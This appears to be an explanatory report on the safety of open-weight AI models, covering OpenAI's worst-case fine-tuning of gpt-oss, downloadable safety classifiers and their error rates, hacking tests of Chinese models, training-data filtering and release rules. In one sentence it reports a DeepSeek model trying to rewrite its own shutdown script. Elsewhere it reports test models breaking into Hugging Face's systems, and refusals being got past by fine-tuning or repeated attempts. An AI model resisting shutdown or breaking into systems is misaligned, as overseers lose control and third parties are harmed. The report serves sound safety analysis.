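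### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes. OpenAI warned in the model card that attackers could retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. It also said businesses would sometimes need to add safeguards to match those built into OpenAI's own products.

OpenAI therefore tested how dangerous the larger model could become without safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe retraining it to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

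The retrained model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. It still did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High under its framework. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version didn't reach High in biology or hacking.

Wallace and colleagues also checked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as the released version. The retrained version did somewhat better than other open-weight models, but the researchers hadn't retrained those models, so this comparison probably overstates the added risk.

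Testing the model that an attacker could build is much more informative than counting how often the released version refuses. But the result depends on the training methods of 2025, and people will still have the weights when better methods are available. OpenAI also couldn't use the same argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical at hacking.

### Classifiers that anyone can download

The main published classifiers differ mostly in who writes the rules.

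Meta's current version, Llama Guard 4, came out in April 2025. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, it reads text or images from prompts and answers, labels them safe or unsafe, and lists the categories that any unsafe content violates. One of these categories, which Meta chose, covers attempts to abuse the tools that run a chatbot's code (NVIDIA, 2025).

Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also judge prompts and answers by rules their developers set. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on testing the safety of reasoning models, lists 10,500 training examples for ShieldGemma and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard. Examples vary in quality, so these totals alone don't show which classifier is better.

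OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead lets the deployer write the policy, which can cover almost anything. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The model returns a verdict with its reasoning, which the forum's staff can read. However, OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the policy.

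The published version is also less accurate than the one OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to apply several policies at once and counted as correct only if it got every label right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal reasoner.

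Shieldstral, a newer classifier from the French developer Mistral, applies custom rules and answers quickly. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the deployer writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and gets back a score, so they can also choose the threshold. The Decoder reports that on policies absent from its training, Shieldstral does worse than two models that reason before they answer.

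| Classifier | Year | Parameters | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 2 or 9 billion | Set by Google |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | Set by Meta |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Set by Alibaba |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 or 120 billion | Written by the deployer |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | 3 billion | Written by the deployer |

### Errors and speed

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares 15 downloadable classifiers on the same tests. Its authors built a competing classifier, so they may have chosen tests that suit it, but they have less reason to favour Alibaba's classifiers over Meta's. The ranges below cover the three groups of tests with published rates for both kinds of error. The times are medians, measured with one request running at a time.

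| Classifier | Harmful content missed | Harmless content flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 8–26% | 0–5% | 153 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 9–33% | 1–4% | 97 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 14–39% | 1–12% | 37 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 16–69% | 5–24% | 86 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 38–66% | 1–8% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 27–51% | 9–18% | 21 ms |

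The smallest Qwen3Guard model misses fewer harms than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 in all three groups, and takes little more than half the time. Llama Guard 4 isn't clearly better than Llama Guard 3. In one group, it cut missed harms from 38% to 16% but raised false positives from 8% to 24%, which may mean it simply flags more. In another, both rates got slightly worse.

These false positive rates come from test sets, so they aren't comparable with rates on real traffic. A business that wants to know how often a classifier would interrupt its customers has to test it on those customers' messages.

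Where a deployer places a classifier can matter as much as which classifier they choose. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested classifiers on AI agents that act in physical settings. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked what the agent perceived, but 18.39% when it checked the agent's plans. When Llama Guard checked what the agent perceived, the agent completed 59.20% of safe tasks, compared with 61.87% without a classifier.

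The need for speed limits the choice further. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system in commercial use, set a limit of 100 milliseconds per check. The small models it tested often stopped attacks about as well as larger ones but blocked far more legitimate requests. A small company with one cheap graphics card may therefore have to accept more false positives than a large company.

### What Chinese developers release

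China's leading open-weight models are now close enough to the frontier for these gaps to matter. On hacking tests, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. UK AISI said its tests of recent open models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

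The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)'s *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a more uneven pattern of refusals. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

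CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers on and ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added safeguards. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai's refusal training is worse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. CAISI also left the refusal training in place, so its results understate how much help an attacker could get by removing it.

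Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. K3 was less capable at hacking than the best closed models. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. But it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

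Some Chinese developers filter their hosted services. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 on Moonshot's service with the company's filter on and on another host without it. The audit also turned off the model's reasoning in the second setup, so it can't isolate the filter's effect.

DeepSeek's downloadable weights come without the provider's guardrails. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without those guardrails and 12% with them.

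Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. By 2 September, people had downloaded the main model 94,403 times and a smaller version 441,348 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The delay gave defenders a short head start, but any classifier Z.ai built in those two weeks protects only the people who choose to run it.

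### Whether publishing a classifier is enough

Supporters of published classifiers argue that small companies need a usable default. A school or hobby forum can't collect thousands of labelled examples or hire a safety team. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded to build shared safety tools so that smaller platforms don't have to build their own.

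But some of these default classifiers miss a lot of harmful content, and others require deployers to write their own policies. A school that installs the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 may assume it is protected, although the classifier missed at least 38% of harmful content in each group of tests. If the school uses gpt-oss-safeguard, it has to write its own policy, because, as *AprielGuard* (2025) notes, OpenAI doesn't supply one. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write policies, but someone at the school still has to write one and test it. These are reasons to publish better classifiers with ready-made policies, since many small deployers would otherwise have no classifier.

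Most people use AI through somebody else's service, so a classifier run by the hosting company could still stop a user who has a sudden violent idea, though critics are right that publishing one can't stop a deployer who means harm. Few such users own the hardware to run a model like GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill about 47 graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory each, the size that can run Shieldstral.

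A more serious attacker can rent the hardware or find a host that doesn't filter. UK AISI estimated that a long automated attack on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2.

The strictest position is that developers shouldn't release the weights of a model that needs a classifier to be safe. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He argued that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

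The best counterexample is Hugging Face's response when OpenAI's test models broke into its systems in July. The company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence which stops one attack can then stop millions more. Hugging Face needed an unrestricted model quickly and could use an open-weight one without anybody's permission. A trusted access programme could have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face had already joined one or could get approved during the attack.

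Defenders of open release can also point out that other models remain available when one developer withholds its own. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that the US has no competitive alternative at the price customers want.

This argument is much weaker for the first model to reach a dangerous level, because publishing it ends the head start defenders would otherwise have. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about Chinese models may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to run code on any of the 41 targets. That result was reassuring about K3 in July, but it is weak evidence about K3's successors, and a developer can't recall the weights if the next test finds dangerous capabilities.

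### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Developers can also try to build protection into the weights by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information, whereas filtering aims to keep the model from learning it. If filtering works, an attacker has to teach the model the missing information.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering material related to biological threats out of a model's training data can work fairly well as a safeguard. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, intended to restore the knowledge. They held out better than models with other protections against all but one of the attacks. Ordinary, harmless retraining also weakened some of the other protections, but not the filtering. Businesses often retrain open-weight models for their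 own work, and could accidentally remove a safeguard that doesn't withstand it.

OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, whose training data hadn't had the same cuts, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

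The two results are compatible. A model can still learn from the half of a dataset that a filter leaves in, and comparing two models that differ in many ways is a poor test of the filter's effect. OpenAI's result still shows that a developer can't assume its filter worked just because it removed a lot of text.

Protection that withstands 300 million tokens of retraining may still fail with more. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, so 300 million is less than 0.03% of the amount used to train it. An attacker with the million-dollar budget that OpenAI imagined could afford far more retraining, if they could find the right data. A filtered model may also be able to look up the information removed from its training data. OpenAI has found that web browsing substantially improves models' scores on tests of biological risk.

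Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology, because writing and repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as hacking. Filters can also produce a kind of false positive by removing too much ordinary virology. The model then becomes worse at virology for everyone, and the developer can't fix this with trusted access. A laboratory could retrain the model on its own data, but so could an attacker with similar data.

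### Rules for open-weight releases

European rules become stricter as open-weight models become more capable. The EU's code of practice requires developers to document their models but exempts free, open-source ones. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that a model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk. The AI Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The drafters of the code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

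The code also requires developers to protect these models' weights from theft, but this duty ends once they publish them. A developer that wants to publish still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can't rely on a classifier that downloaders may leave out, so it needs evidence that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm or that the protections inside the weights will last.

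The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google and Mistral, but not Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Companies that are not on the list can meet the Act's requirements in another way.

The US had no comparable rule by the summer of 2026. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk covered certain closed models but apparently not open ones. In August, Axios reported that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. China hadn't settled its approach either. Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for both more open source and AI that remains secure and controllable.

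DeepSeek wrote its own rules in December. Under the policy it published on the 3rd, approval to offer a model online doesn't include approval to publish the weights. DeepSeek rates each model separately on hacking, chemical and biological harm, manipulation and loss of control:

- **L1:** If the model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model, standard procedures apply.
- **L2:** If it matches or beats that model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must analyse the risks, reduce them and get approval from its ethics committee.
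- **L3:** If it matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also document a safety margin below its limits for unacceptable risk.

At DeepSeek, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, insiders decide what is safe enough. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, reports that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary.

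Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its online service, so the results won't depend on safeguards that downloaders lack. As ChinaTechNews describes the test, though, DeepSeek removes only those filters, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to stop refusing when testing it. A model could pass DeepSeek's test because it refuses dangerous requests, and an attacker could then remove the refusals.

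Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, DeepSeek's tiers have no fixed baseline year, so an ability that requires committee approval this year may need only standard checks next year.
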